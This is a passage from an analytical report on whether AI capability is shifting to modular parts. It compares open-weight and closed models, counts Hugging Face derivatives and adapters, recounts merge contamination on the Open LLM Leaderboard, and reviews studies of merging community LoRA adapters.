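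The record covers only 13 models from a single company, and the test text is a small sample of that company's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though the blogger doubts this. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch is partly catching up and may not last. Under either explanation, the work took place inside OpenAI.

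The record doesn't show how much outsiders add, though, because it covers only base models. If agent skills doubled what people could do with GPT-5.2, the model's loss would stay the same. Kaplan (2026) published a similar falling curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning.

### How far behind open-weight models are

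Outsiders can freely merge a model or attach adapters to it only if they can download its weights. Some developers sell fine-tuning of closed models, but on their own terms. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models is therefore roughly how far behind independent modifiers start.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI identified the best available open-weight model and measured how long it had been since the leading model was no better, within statistical uncertainty. Mozilla's September report, *The state of open source AI* (2026), compares scores on several indexes and the length of tasks that models can complete. Hugging Face published its review, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on November 30, and the Chinese news article *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported its main figures. Estimates of hacking ability come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight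 models* and from the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Measure | How far open-weight models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must score strictly higher; 8 ECI points | Epoch AI |
| ECI on September 1, 2026 | 5 points | Mozilla |
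| Length of task completed | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Overall leaderboard, November 2026 | 2 to 5 months | 凤凰网科技 |
| Hacking ability, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These estimates probably make open models look slightly better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers aim harder at public benchmarks, and that leading labs sometimes hold back their best models. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch's estimate of the average lag was three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025, and four months in early 2026. But Mozilla calculates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up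 in about 11 months, but two fitted trends are weak support for that forecast.

The gap between open and closed models also varies widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. 凤凰网科技 reports that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks on a software engineering test, against 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader. On a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other open models scored below 10%. Mozilla finds that closed models lead by the most in professional knowledge work, where Fable 5 is 92 Elo points above Kimi K3, which by the usual Elo formula means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

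A short lag between open and closed models can simply mean that more large developers are near the front, so it isn't evidence of modularity. One company trained Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion weights, and its near match with a closed model need not have involved any adapter or merge. The open models that lead these comparisons are their developers' own releases. If outside modifications added a lot of general ability, some modified version would probably appear near the top.

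The lag limits what independent modifiers can achieve. They start four to six months behind the best closed model and must close that gap just to match it, and by then its developer may have released another. They can still lead on some narrow tasks.

### Few foundations, many customisers

The shared-foundations forecast rests mainly on costs. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Training is a huge fixed cost, and serving each extra customer adds little. The same model can also serve lawyers, programmers and translators, so a developer spreads the cost over many markets. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they described fierce competition among the leading developers, but worried that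 the market could tip towards one of them, or that developers would use their position to dominate the products built on their models.

A hypothetical example shows why this favours a few base models and many firms that customise them. Suppose a base model costs $500 million to train and $50,000 to adapt, and 1,000 firms each want their own version. If they share one base model, the total is $550 million, or $550,000 per firm. If each trains its own, the total is $500 billion. A second shared base model would add $500,000 per firm, which the firms might well pay to avoid depending on one supplier, but they would be unlikely to pay for a hundredth.

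Large American open-weight releases in 2026 followed this pattern, and many were built on models from Chinese companies. Hugging Face's summer review found that most US open releases of over 100 billion weights in the first seven months of the year were versions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese financial news report. Americans had fine-tuned the Chinese models, quantized them, converted them to other file formats or adapted them to particular chips.

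They had few domestic models of that size to start from. In five of the seven months, the largest original American open release had fewer than 130 billion weights, while the largest Chinese one each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. The main exceptions were NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. Licences probably helped too, since 81% of the Chinese models above 20 billion weights carried one of two standard licences that permit modification and commercial use, compared with 29% of American models in that range.

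The chip companies NVIDIA and AMD each posted more than 200 new models, many of them tuned to show off their hardware. AMD released no original base model of over 100 billion weights in that period. Quantizing or converting a model adds no new ability, so a good deal of this activity was repackaging. The pattern may not last, because 凤凰网科技 lists new models in the autumn from Meta, NVIDIA, Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab. But that would only change which firms supply the base models, and perhaps add a few more.

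### When performance is good enough

In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), written with Michael Raynor, the business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that whether integrated products beat modular ones depends on whether the product is good enough yet. While customers still want more performance than anyone can deliver, a firm that designs all the parts together wins, because standard interfaces keep engineers from getting the most performance out of the product. Once the product does more than most customers need, they stop paying for improvements and start to care about price, convenience and how well it fits their own needs. Specialists who make interchangeable parts then take over. The computer industry moved in this direction, from mainframes made entirely by one firm to personal computers that anyone could assemble from bought parts.

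In 2007 Christensen wrongly predicted that Apple wouldn't succeed with the iPhone, a tightly integrated product, which was an embarrassing failure for the theory. Buyers evidently kept valuing what integration improved long after phones could make calls well enough.

For AI, "good enough" varies from task to task, so both halves of the theory may apply at once. Nobody doing hard scientific work would regard the open models as adequate at 13% against 63%. In software engineering, the gap is much smaller. 凤凰网科技 gives an average cost per task of $3.99 for GLM-5.3 and $13.41 for Claude Fable 5. Over 100 tasks, a customer would pay $399 for GLM-5.3 to solve 69 or $1,341 for Claude Fable 5 to solve 70. The extra solution costs $942, which some customers would pay, but surely not many.

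People who expect a modular future mainly reply that most uses don't need the best model. Some analysts who study the frontier closely agree with that premise. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is already too high for many tasks, and they exclude whole industries from their benchmark for that reason. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. When Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about the difficulties of open models, only 17% complained of poor performance, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure.

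The reply is persuasive about usage but less so about where capability comes from, because a cheap model that is good enough is usually still a whole model from a large developer. The reply also depends on people's needs staying the same. When models could write only short functions, nobody asked them to run a project for a day, and a customer who finds today's model adequate may later give it harder work.

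### What the two forecasts predict

If the integration forecast is right, the best results on hard tasks will keep coming from a firm's model running in that firm's own harness, and outsiders won't be able to close the gap by swapping in their own tools. Popular add-ons will lose most of their benefit when the next base model arrives. The gap between open and closed models will persist on hard tasks even if it disappears on easy ones. Evidence against the forecast would include an outside harness that regularly gets better results from a model than its developer's harness does, or old modules that keep their benefit when moved to new base models.

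The shared-foundations forecast is compatible with a small gap or none. Under this forecast, few organisations will train large base models while customised versions multiply, and most of those versions will derive from a handful of model families. Customising should improve performance on particular jobs without raising general ability much above the base model's. The clearest evidence against the forecast would be a model assembled from many outsiders' contributions that beat its base model across a wide range of tasks and kept beating later releases from the base model's developer.

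## What model hub statistics show

Modules can supply more of AI's capability only if people make many of them, and model hubs give a rough count. Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, 凤凰网科技 reports, and users had built over 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone. These figures are counts of files, though, and a file may hold a new skill or just a compressed copy of someone else's model.

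### How fast derivatives are multiplying

The number of Qwen derivatives depends heavily on the definition. In the spring edition of Hugging Face's review, Ghosh, Kaffee and colleagues (2026) gave more than 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag counts. The summer edition, which Constellation Research quotes, gave 151,448. At about the same time, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out that Alibaba runs its own hub, ModelScope, which may account for some of the gap.

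Hugging Face's counts suggest steady growth in Qwen derivatives. Users posted 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. The total rose from 151,448 in mid-August to 170,000 at the end of November, or about 170 a day, so the pace was probably much the same in the autumn. The whole site added about 530,000 models from January to July 2026, or 2,500 a day, so Qwen derivatives made up roughly 8% of new models.

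In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, according to 凤凰网科技. A repository holds the page and files for one model, dataset or app.

### Most models go almost unused

华尔街见闻 reports that by the summer, 85.6% of models on the hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. With 2.96 million models on the site, that 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories. On average, each had about 8,000 times as many downloads as a repository outside the group.

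In March, Ghosh and colleagues reported that only about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads. This figure and the summer one can't both be right if they count the same thing. The hub had 2 million models in March, so about a million would have had 200 downloads or more, compared with about 426,000 in the summer. New models don't explain the drop, because a model's lifetime total can't fall, and people are unlikely to have deleted over half a million fairly popular models. Ghosh and colleagues don't describe their method, but they may have left out models that nobody had ever downloaded. They also found that use was very concentrated, with the top 200 models accounting for 49.6% of downloads.

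The most downloaded models are mostly small and old. *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, an embedding model, turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that search software can find similar passages. It had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026). That is around 85 a second, presumably nearly all by machines. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 13 of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%.

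Small models lead in downloads partly because developers release so many of them. The ATOM Project, which tracks the use of open models, corrects for this by comparing only the ten most popular models in each size range. Ghosh and colleagues report that, on this measure, the median model with 1 to 9 billion weights has only about four times as many downloads as the median model with more than 100 billion.

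These figures do not rank models by ability. Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as all of Moonshot's models, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of the most capable open models. The popularity of an embedding model is also some evidence for modularity, because embedding models are usually one part of a larger search system. Because downloads are so concentrated, the number of models cannot be used to measure how much people rely on them.

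Ghosh and colleagues report that interest in a model tends to peak almost as soon as it comes out and lasts about six weeks on average. Such brief interest fits poorly with Raffel's hope that contributors would keep improving the same model for years.

### What kinds of derivatives people make

*hf derivatives monthly*, a table of data on Hugging Face, groups the derivatives of 20 organisations' models by type. The table is undated, but its total for Qwen falls between the March and August counts. The shares below come from its figures.

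| Organisation behind the base model | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 70% | 21% | 7% | 1% |
| Google | 74,703 | 52% | 43% | 4% | under 1% |
| Meta (without its Facebook account) | 38,818 | 34% | 54% | 9% | 2% |
| OpenAI | 16,596 | 22% | 74% | 4% | under 1% |
| Mistral | 13,554 | 44% | 32% | 16% | 8% |
| Black Forest Labs (images) | 38,823 | 97% | 2% | 1% | under 1% |
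| Stability AI (images) | 12,939 | 83% | 15% | 2% | under 1% |
| Runway (images) | 3,334 | 82% | 18% | under 1% | 0% |
| All 20 organisations | 423,899 | 53% | 39% | 6% | 1% |

Adapters are the most common kind overall, which seems to support the modular forecasts. The original table has a column for merges, but it contains zero for every organisation, so whoever compiled it evidently failed to capture them. Even if everything under "other" were a merge, merges would make up only 1.4% of the total, although uploaders may have labelled some merges as fine-tunes.

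The table also seems to undercount repackaging. It lists 9,564 quantized versions of Qwen models, but The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, usually in quantized form. One likely reason is that the table counts only models derived directly from Qwen's own uploads. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a Qwen model and someone else converts the result, the converted file counts as derived from the hobbyist's model.

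Qwen itself published only 54 of those 28,531 conversions. If the summer count of 151,448 includes them all, then about 19% of Qwen derivatives are models whose format, and usually precision, was changed without any further training. The conversions are still useful. The program llama.cpp, which runs GGUF files, can now handle models of up to about 2.8 trillion weights.

Repackaging is also growing fastest. According to theCUBE Research, the number of repositories that declare GGUF support rose by 464% over the first seven months of 2026. The number associated with PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, and Transformers, its general model library, rose by about 16%. The total number of models on the hub rose by 22%, so PEFT's share apparently shrank a little. The GGUF increase is so steep that a change in how people label their files may explain some of it.

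*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) finds the same order in a longer record, a weekly history of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. In the later version of the study, quantization rose about fivefold, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, rose 1.4-fold.

Some fine-tunes in these counts come from the original developer. Horwitz and colleagues' *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* maps how models on the hub descend from one another, and its underlying data list QwQ-32B as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba's Qwen team made both. QwQ-32B therefore counts as another derivative on the hub, even though it is the kind of in-house development that the integration forecast predicts.

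### Who stands between developer and user

Independent developers, who have no company or university behind them, increased their share of downloads from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and at times had more than half, according to data from Longpre and colleagues. Industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. The researchers describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage the main base models or build artistic adapters for them.

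This download data is better evidence for fragmentation than the number of models, because it measures what people download and not just what is uploaded. But it attributes each download to whoever uploaded the file, so a compressed Qwen model downloaded from a volunteer's account counts as the volunteer's, even though Alibaba trained it.

*Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an analysis by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, traces each language model back through its declared parents and credits its downloads to the developer of the original base model. By this count, Qwen's share of language-model downloads rose from 7% in July 2024 to 29% in September 2025 and 51% a year later, while Meta's fell from 30% to about 5%. The same downloads can therefore look more concentrated when credited to the original developer than when credited to the uploader.

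The site also calculates the share of each developer's downloads that went to copies on other people's accounts. In September 2026 this was 38% for Qwen, 70% for Mistral and 8% for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure may be low because it released its gpt-oss models already compressed to about 4 bits per weight, which left less for others to do. If so, the size of the intermediary layer depends partly on how conveniently developers package their own releases.

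Crediting the base model can also mislead. The very popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is a fine-tune of a small general-purpose model that a researcher posted under the account name nreimers. In The Stochastic Parrot's ranking beyond language models, that account comes first, with 258 million downloads in September, ahead of Google. But the later fine-tuning, on about a billion pairs of sentences, made the model good at search. The derivative therefore supplied most of what users want, which neither way of counting downloads would show.

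Tracing what went into a model's training is getting harder. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The decline is a problem for routing methods that need such data.

### How models change down the family tree

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) links 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, 13 by quantization and 5 by fine-tuning. Only two of the 18 had descendants, and both were fine-tunes, so in this family, at least, people built on fine-tunes rather than quantized copies.

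The researchers borrowed methods from genetics to study what gets passed on between models. They treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA, and measured how much the text of two records overlapped, giving more weight to rare terms. Models from one family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its child. This wouldn't happen if the changes were random, so people seem to alter models in similar ways.

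The study compares models' descriptions, not their weights or abilities, so it can't quite show that fine-tuners mostly repeat one another's work. Two people who use the same fine-tuning software may get nearly identical tags for models that do quite different things.

The changes had three clear directions:

- **Licences became looser.** Models under Meta's Llama 3 licence, which has its own conditions, tended to have descendants labelled with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Some of these labels depart from the terms of the parent model.
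- **Languages narrowed.** Models that supported many languages tended to have descendants that listed only English.
- **Documentation shrank.** Descendants had shorter descriptions, more often filled in from a template or by software. Across the hub, a third of models had no description file at all, and the median length of the rest was 238 words.

The licence and documentation findings matter for oversight because any warning or condition the original developer attaches may be gone after a few generations, even if nobody meant to hide it.

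Laufer and colleagues also tracked the ten largest families over time. Each followed an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. This could be because people leave an ageing base model for a newer one, or because users have already made most of the versions they want.

### Why image generation runs on adapters

Most derivatives of image-generation models are adapters. The share is 82% for Runway's models, which include an early version of Stable Diffusion from 2022, and 83% for those of Stability AI, the company behind most later versions. For Black Forest Labs, whose Flux models appeared in 2024, it is 97%. Laufer and colleagues found that the company's FLUX.1-dev had more direct derivatives than any other model on the hub. AI World lists image and video tools, including the ComfyUI software, among the main drivers of downloads in 2025.

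The likely explanation is that people making pictures may need a particular face, product or drawing style that the base model has never seen and that is hard to describe in words. A few dozen example images are often enough to train an adapter for it, and the user can quickly see whether it worked. A newer base model won't make the adapter unnecessary unless its developer trained it on that same face or style, although the user may have to retrain the adapter to work with the new model.

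With text, it is usually easier to put instructions, examples or whole documents into the prompt. If the base model still can't do the job, the next one may be able to. Improvements also take longer to check, since a fine-tuned model can write fluently while getting more facts wrong. And many text, speech and search models are small enough that people can fine-tune every weight.

The contrast has exceptions. Adapters make up 70% of Qwen's derivatives, and although some belong to Qwen's image models, a great many must be for text. Popular fine-tuning tools produce LoRA adapters by default, so the count can include students' practice runs as well as finished products. Illustrious, an anime-style model from OnomaAI Research, is an exception among image models. Only 5% of its 3,010 derivatives in the table are adapters, but many of its users share adapters on Civitai, a hub for image models that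 Hugging Face's figures don't cover.

Image generation is where outsiders most clearly supply something the base model lacks, but each adapter's contribution is narrow. Ten thousand styles make an image model far more useful to illustrators without improving its understanding of a scene.

### What the counts leave out

Closed models barely appear in hub statistics, because nobody can download them. Using Claude or GPT all day adds nothing to the count, and neither does fine-tuning a model and keeping the result private. As The AI Wire notes, the summer report warns that its figures don't capture paid access over the internet, private deployment or overall market share. The figures therefore show how people use open models, but not what share of all AI use depends on modules.

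Download counts are a poor measure of use. A company might download Qwen once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated test that downloads a small model on every run may add thousands to the count. AI World warns that the data include repeat downloads by the same user, some of them meant to raise a model's ranking. Interconnects, a newsletter that tracks open models, ignores derivatives with five downloads or fewer for similar reasons.

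Download totals from different studies don't match. According to TNW, Alibaba claims 3 billion Qwen downloads, about 47% more than the 2.045 billion Hugging Face recorded. Longpre and colleagues' 2.2 billion downloads cover five years and 851,000 models, yet all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone had 1.55 billion in seven months of 2026. A surge in automated traffic could explain this, but it seems more likely that the two sources count such traffic differently. Trends within one source are therefore more reliable than comparisons between sources.

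For the question of modules, the biggest gap in the data is parentage. In the Model Atlas study, uploaders had declared what a model was made from for fewer than 30% of models. The totals for derivatives are therefore minimums, and the breakdown by kind could be badly skewed. Suppose a hub has 100 adapters and 100 fine-tunes. If software fills in the parent for 90 of the adapters, but uploaders name it for only 30 of the fine-tunes, the records will show 75% adapters when the true share is 50%. A similar effect may be inflating the adapter shares in the table, since an adapter's file normally contains the name of its base. Researchers have methods for inferring missing parents from the weights, but the published counts rely on what uploaders declare.

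### Which forecast the counts favour

The counts fit the forecast of shared foundations better than the other forecasts in the previous sections. Qwen, Google, Black Forest Labs and Meta supplied the base models for 68% of the derivatives in the 20-organisation table. Their share of the whole hub is lower, because smaller developers' models also have derivatives. But for the true spread to be even, the derivatives that don't list a base model would have to come overwhelmingly from other developers' models. Meta's decline shows that the leading family can change within two years. When it does, users seem to concentrate on another large developer's models.

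The work of making parts has clearly spread across many developers. Hundreds of thousands of derivatives exist, and independent uploaders account for a large share of downloads. The work of assembling parts has also spread to some extent, because a user who downloads a converted or adapted model is often running something that its original developer never packaged or tested.

The figures give much less support to the idea that capability now comes from many sources. The fastest-growing kind of derivative adds no skill, most models have hardly any users, and image adapters add mainly narrow content. All-MiniLM shows that a fine-tune can occasionally matter more than its base. The figures barely test the integration forecast, because the closed systems it concerns aren't on the hub.

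Parts outside the weights may be becoming more common. Apps for agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol made up about 20% of the new apps on Hugging Face that its staff could classify in the first nine months of 2026, up from 3% in 2024, according to 凤凰网科技. That is much faster growth than the adapter library had, and these apps can work with closed models as well as open ones. But an app count, like a model count, doesn't measure how much each one adds to capability.

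## Whether merged models and reused adapters beat simpler alternatives

Tests are a more direct way to measure what modules add. A high rank on a public leaderboard, however, is weaker evidence for merging than it looks. For a while, merges that hobbyists made at home topped the best-known ranking of open models. But anyone with data for tuning a merge could instead use it to fine-tune a model in the ordinary way, so a merge has to beat that simpler method or cost less.

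### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, after its researchers found it nearly impossible to reproduce the scores that developers published for their own models. The leaderboard tested every model on the same questions in the same way, and anyone could submit a model. By mid-2024 it had evaluated about 7,500 models and had around 300,000 users a month, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

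Merging suited this contest because one person could quickly make many merged models. A popular method, SLERP, moves from one model's weights to another's along an arc instead of a straight line. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, rishiraj writes that SLERP merges generally scored higher than the models they combined. People then merged the high-scoring merges with one another. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) report in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that many of the leaderboard's top models came from merging.

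The usual figure for merged models' share of the leaderboard is 30%. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) gives it in a footnote without explaining the count. Crisostomi, who worked on that paper, repeats the figure in a 2026 thesis, but the leaderboard had closed by then, so this is hardly a second count. The true share may have been higher, because some uploaders listed merges as ordinary models, as fblgit complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*. The 30% is also a share of the whole leaderboard, not of its upper ranks.

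### Contamination and lucky winners

A model is contaminated if its training data included the test questions or close copies of them. Merging spread contamination because people built on whichever models scored well. Users suspected that Marcoroni-7B-v3 had been trained on questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The leaderboard's maintainers never flagged it, and it went into many merges before its makers removed it. In the discussion that rishiraj started, one user traced Beagle14-7B, a popular merge by Maxime Labonne, back through three other models to Marcoroni. Labonne was embarrassed to have spread contaminated models and proposed flagging all of them, but said that merges at the time still seemed to perform better than the clean models.

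Hugging Face decided to hide merges from the Open LLM Leaderboard's default view. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, a thread started by gate369, one merge-maker objected that this put merging in the same category as cheating. The maintainers replied that they couldn't trace what had gone into "merges of merges of merges of deleted models", and that after a few rounds of merging, the scores often didn't carry over to real use. One user's personal impression, which fits the maintainers' experience, was that one fine-tuned model scoring 66.7 worked about as well as merges scoring around 76.

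Some users believed that every model carries a little contamination and that merging adds it up. Horoi and colleagues' experiments, described below, cast doubt on the simplest form of this theory, because merging tends to destroy what only one parent has memorised. Contamination that several parents share is more likely to survive, because their weights changed in similar ways. The maintainers often saw merges of models that had all trained on nearly the same data.

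Even a clean merge could climb the leaderboard by luck. Suppose someone makes 100 merges, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 73.6% on average. Merges of the same parents make many of the same mistakes, so the boost from picking the best one would be smaller in practice. But the tests were public, and people could try as many recipes as they liked before submitting one.

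### Harder tests, a surprising winner and retirement

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all the tests in its ranking with harder ones, because the best models had reached human scores on several of the old tests and some models had trained on the questions. Nine of the top ten models on the new ranking came from the companies that had trained their base models, and the other was a fine-tune. This doesn't prove that merges failed the harder tests, because Hugging Face started the new ranking with a hand-picked list of well-known models. But it did observe that people mostly used new base models, and that few people used some of the old ranking's leaders, which had gone through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning and merging.

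David Noel Ng built a later winner from a single model, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, by repeating seven of its middle layers so that text passed through them twice. Ng (2026) recounts in *LLM Neuroanatomy* that the resulting model, RYS-XLarge, reached first place with no weights changed. The top four models on the archived ranking all descend from it, according to dnhkng (2026), in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, a post under Ng's username.

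That post describes improvements on every test, but the model's description file, *RYS XLarge*, lists a 2% drop in instruction following. It also lists gains of 8% on hard mathematics and 18% on MuSR, a set of long puzzles. Few models did better than chance on MuSR, so a large percentage gain may mean only a few more right answers. Ng found that repeating one layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse. The result is evidence about how models work, and it shows that someone could top the ranking by running existing weights differently.

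The scoring was fragile too. In February 2025, Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected correct mathematics answers over their formatting. Some models moved more than 200 places, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. In March, a Hugging Face employee, burtenshaw, announced that the leaderboard had been retired and recommended community rankings instead. By Hugging Face's count, the leaderboard had evaluated over 11,000 models. One user replied that independent model-makers had lost the only place where they could compare their work with everyone else's.

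A high rank meant that a model had answered more of a fixed set of questions correctly than its rivals under the same conditions. That was an achievement for someone with two gaming cards in a basement, but it was little evidence of who had supplied the ability. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the scores of up to 2,934 models from the second version of the leaderboard. Adding information about each model's parents improved the correlation between predicted and actual scores by as much as 7 to 10 percentage points, so a derivative's results seem to depend a good deal on its ancestors. The ranking also never compared merges with models fine-tuned on the same data.

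### Reusing 958 community adapters

Liu and colleagues made that comparison. One of them, Colin Raffel, had called for communities to build models together, so the team probably wasn't hoping for a negative result.

The researchers collected adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which had more public adapters than any other model at the time, and left out those with no licence, unusual designs or broken files. This left 958 adapters from about 290 contributors, at least half of whom had supplied only one. They chose 62 tasks, ranging from school science and arithmetic to spotting customer complaints on Twitter. Each task had 100 examples, 80 for training and 20 for checking progress.

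Adaptive merging uses the task's examples to tune how much of each adapter to include, whereas a plain average weights them all equally. For their own version, the researchers picked the 30 adapters that did best on those examples, then tuned a separate coefficient for each adapter in each matrix. Llama has 32 layers with seven such matrices in each, so there were up to 30 × 32 × 7 = 6,720 coefficients to tune. Adaptive merging is therefore a kind of training, even though it doesn't retrain the adapters.

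| System | Average accuracy on 62 tasks |
|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama | 0.467 |
| Plain average of 30 random community adapters | 0.496 |
| Adaptive merge of 30 community adapters | 0.652 |
| New adapter trained on the 100 examples | 0.657 |
| New adapter merged with 30 adapters of random numbers | 0.672 |
| New adapter merged with 30 community adapters | 0.675 |

Adaptive merging improved on the unmodified model by 18.5 percentage points, but a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples improved on it by 19 points without any merging. Merging the new adapter with 30 community adapters added another 1.8 points. When the researchers filled the community adapters with random numbers of a similar size, merging still added 1.5 points, so at most 0.3 points came from what those adapters had learned in training.

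Random adapters can't do the tasks by themselves. The merges in this test always included the new adapter, and in a similar merge of 20 adapters the tuning gave it a much larger coefficient than any of the others. Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra adapters act as regularisation, which would keep the system from fitting the 100 examples too closely. They tried several standard regularisation methods while training the new adapter, and the best reached only 0.659. The random adapters therefore helped more than the standard methods, but the researchers don't know exactly how.

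Other merging methods did no better. TIES left the model where it started, at 0.467, and averaging all 958 adapters gave 0.495. π-Tuning reached 0.668 without the ready-made new adapter, but it trains a fresh adapter during the merge, so the result can't be credited to recycling alone.

### When adapters do help one another

Earlier studies had reported large gains from merging adapters, usually ones the researchers had trained themselves. To see whether this explained the difference, Liu and colleagues replaced the community pool with the adapters they had trained for the 62 tasks. For each task, they merged its own adapter with the adapters from other tasks that performed best on that task. The results were consistently better than with community adapters.

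The benefit came only from adapters trained on closely related tasks. When the researchers left out the 5 most helpful adapters for each task, then 10, 15 and 20, the benefit shrank until it was about the same as with random numbers. The task list included many closely related tasks, such as the same logical inference exercise in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. A community adapter for imitating a fictional character, for example, isn't closely related to any of the tasks.

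The main result held on a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 1,956 community adapters. The unmodified model scored 0.578, the adaptive merge 0.657, the new adapter 0.668 and the combination 0.681. Random adapters again closely matched the carefully chosen ones. π-Tuning fell to about 0.25, apparently because its selection method favoured adapters that made unusually large changes to the model.

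Recycling looked somewhat more useful when the researchers had only ten examples per task. A new adapter scored 0.546, while their merge of community adapters alone scored 0.578, and this time the real adapters beat the random ones. It's unclear how either score compares with the unmodified model's, which the study lists as 0.578 in this test but 0.467 in the main one. The higher figure may be a copying mistake, since it is also Qwen's score. If so, community adapters are worth trying when examples are very scarce, though that is also when a person has the least data for finding the right ones.

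Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. The pool may contain useful adapters that current selection methods miss, or community adapters may generally be incompatible with a newly trained one because their makers used different data and training settings. A better search tool would fix the first problem, but fixing the second would be much harder because 290 unconnected contributors would have to agree on how to train. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations, partly because so many adapters have hardly any documentation.

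### Better specialists can make worse merges

Horoi and colleagues found one reason why parts that work well alone may combine badly. They fine-tuned a small language model, T5-Base, separately on seven tasks and saved copies at various points from 2 to 2,048 training steps. Then they merged sets of seven copies from the same step.

The specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2% at 256 steps to 81.9% at 2,048, but their merges got worse over the same period, by 4.5 percentage points with TIES and 3.7 with task arithmetic. Plain averaging was the only method that didn't decline, but it still did worse than the others. Task arithmetic on the less-trained specialists beat TIES, a more sophisticated method, on the fully trained ones. An image model with eight specialists showed the same pattern, and the decline was greater for LoRA adapters than for full fine-tuning.

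Horoi and colleagues trace the decline to the last part of training, when a model has learned the general pattern and is mostly memorising a few difficult or odd examples. When models are merged, the changes that store these examples interfere with one another, so the merged model loses most of the examples and the interference also harms its performance. Stopping each specialist's training early largely avoids the problem.

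This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build from parts on a hub, since contributors naturally upload the version that scores best on its own. They could also post an earlier version, but they would need to know that someone might want to merge it.

Larger models seem to merge more easily. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight specialists of 1 to 64 billion weights each. Bigger models lost less performance when merged, and more of them could be combined. Merges of eight large specialists often handled unfamiliar tasks better than one model trained on all eight tasks. Horoi and colleagues still found the overtraining problem in models of up to 3 billion weights, the largest they tested for it. Adding more parts doesn't help by itself either, since Liu and colleagues did no better with 958 adapters than with 30.

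### Searching for a good recipe

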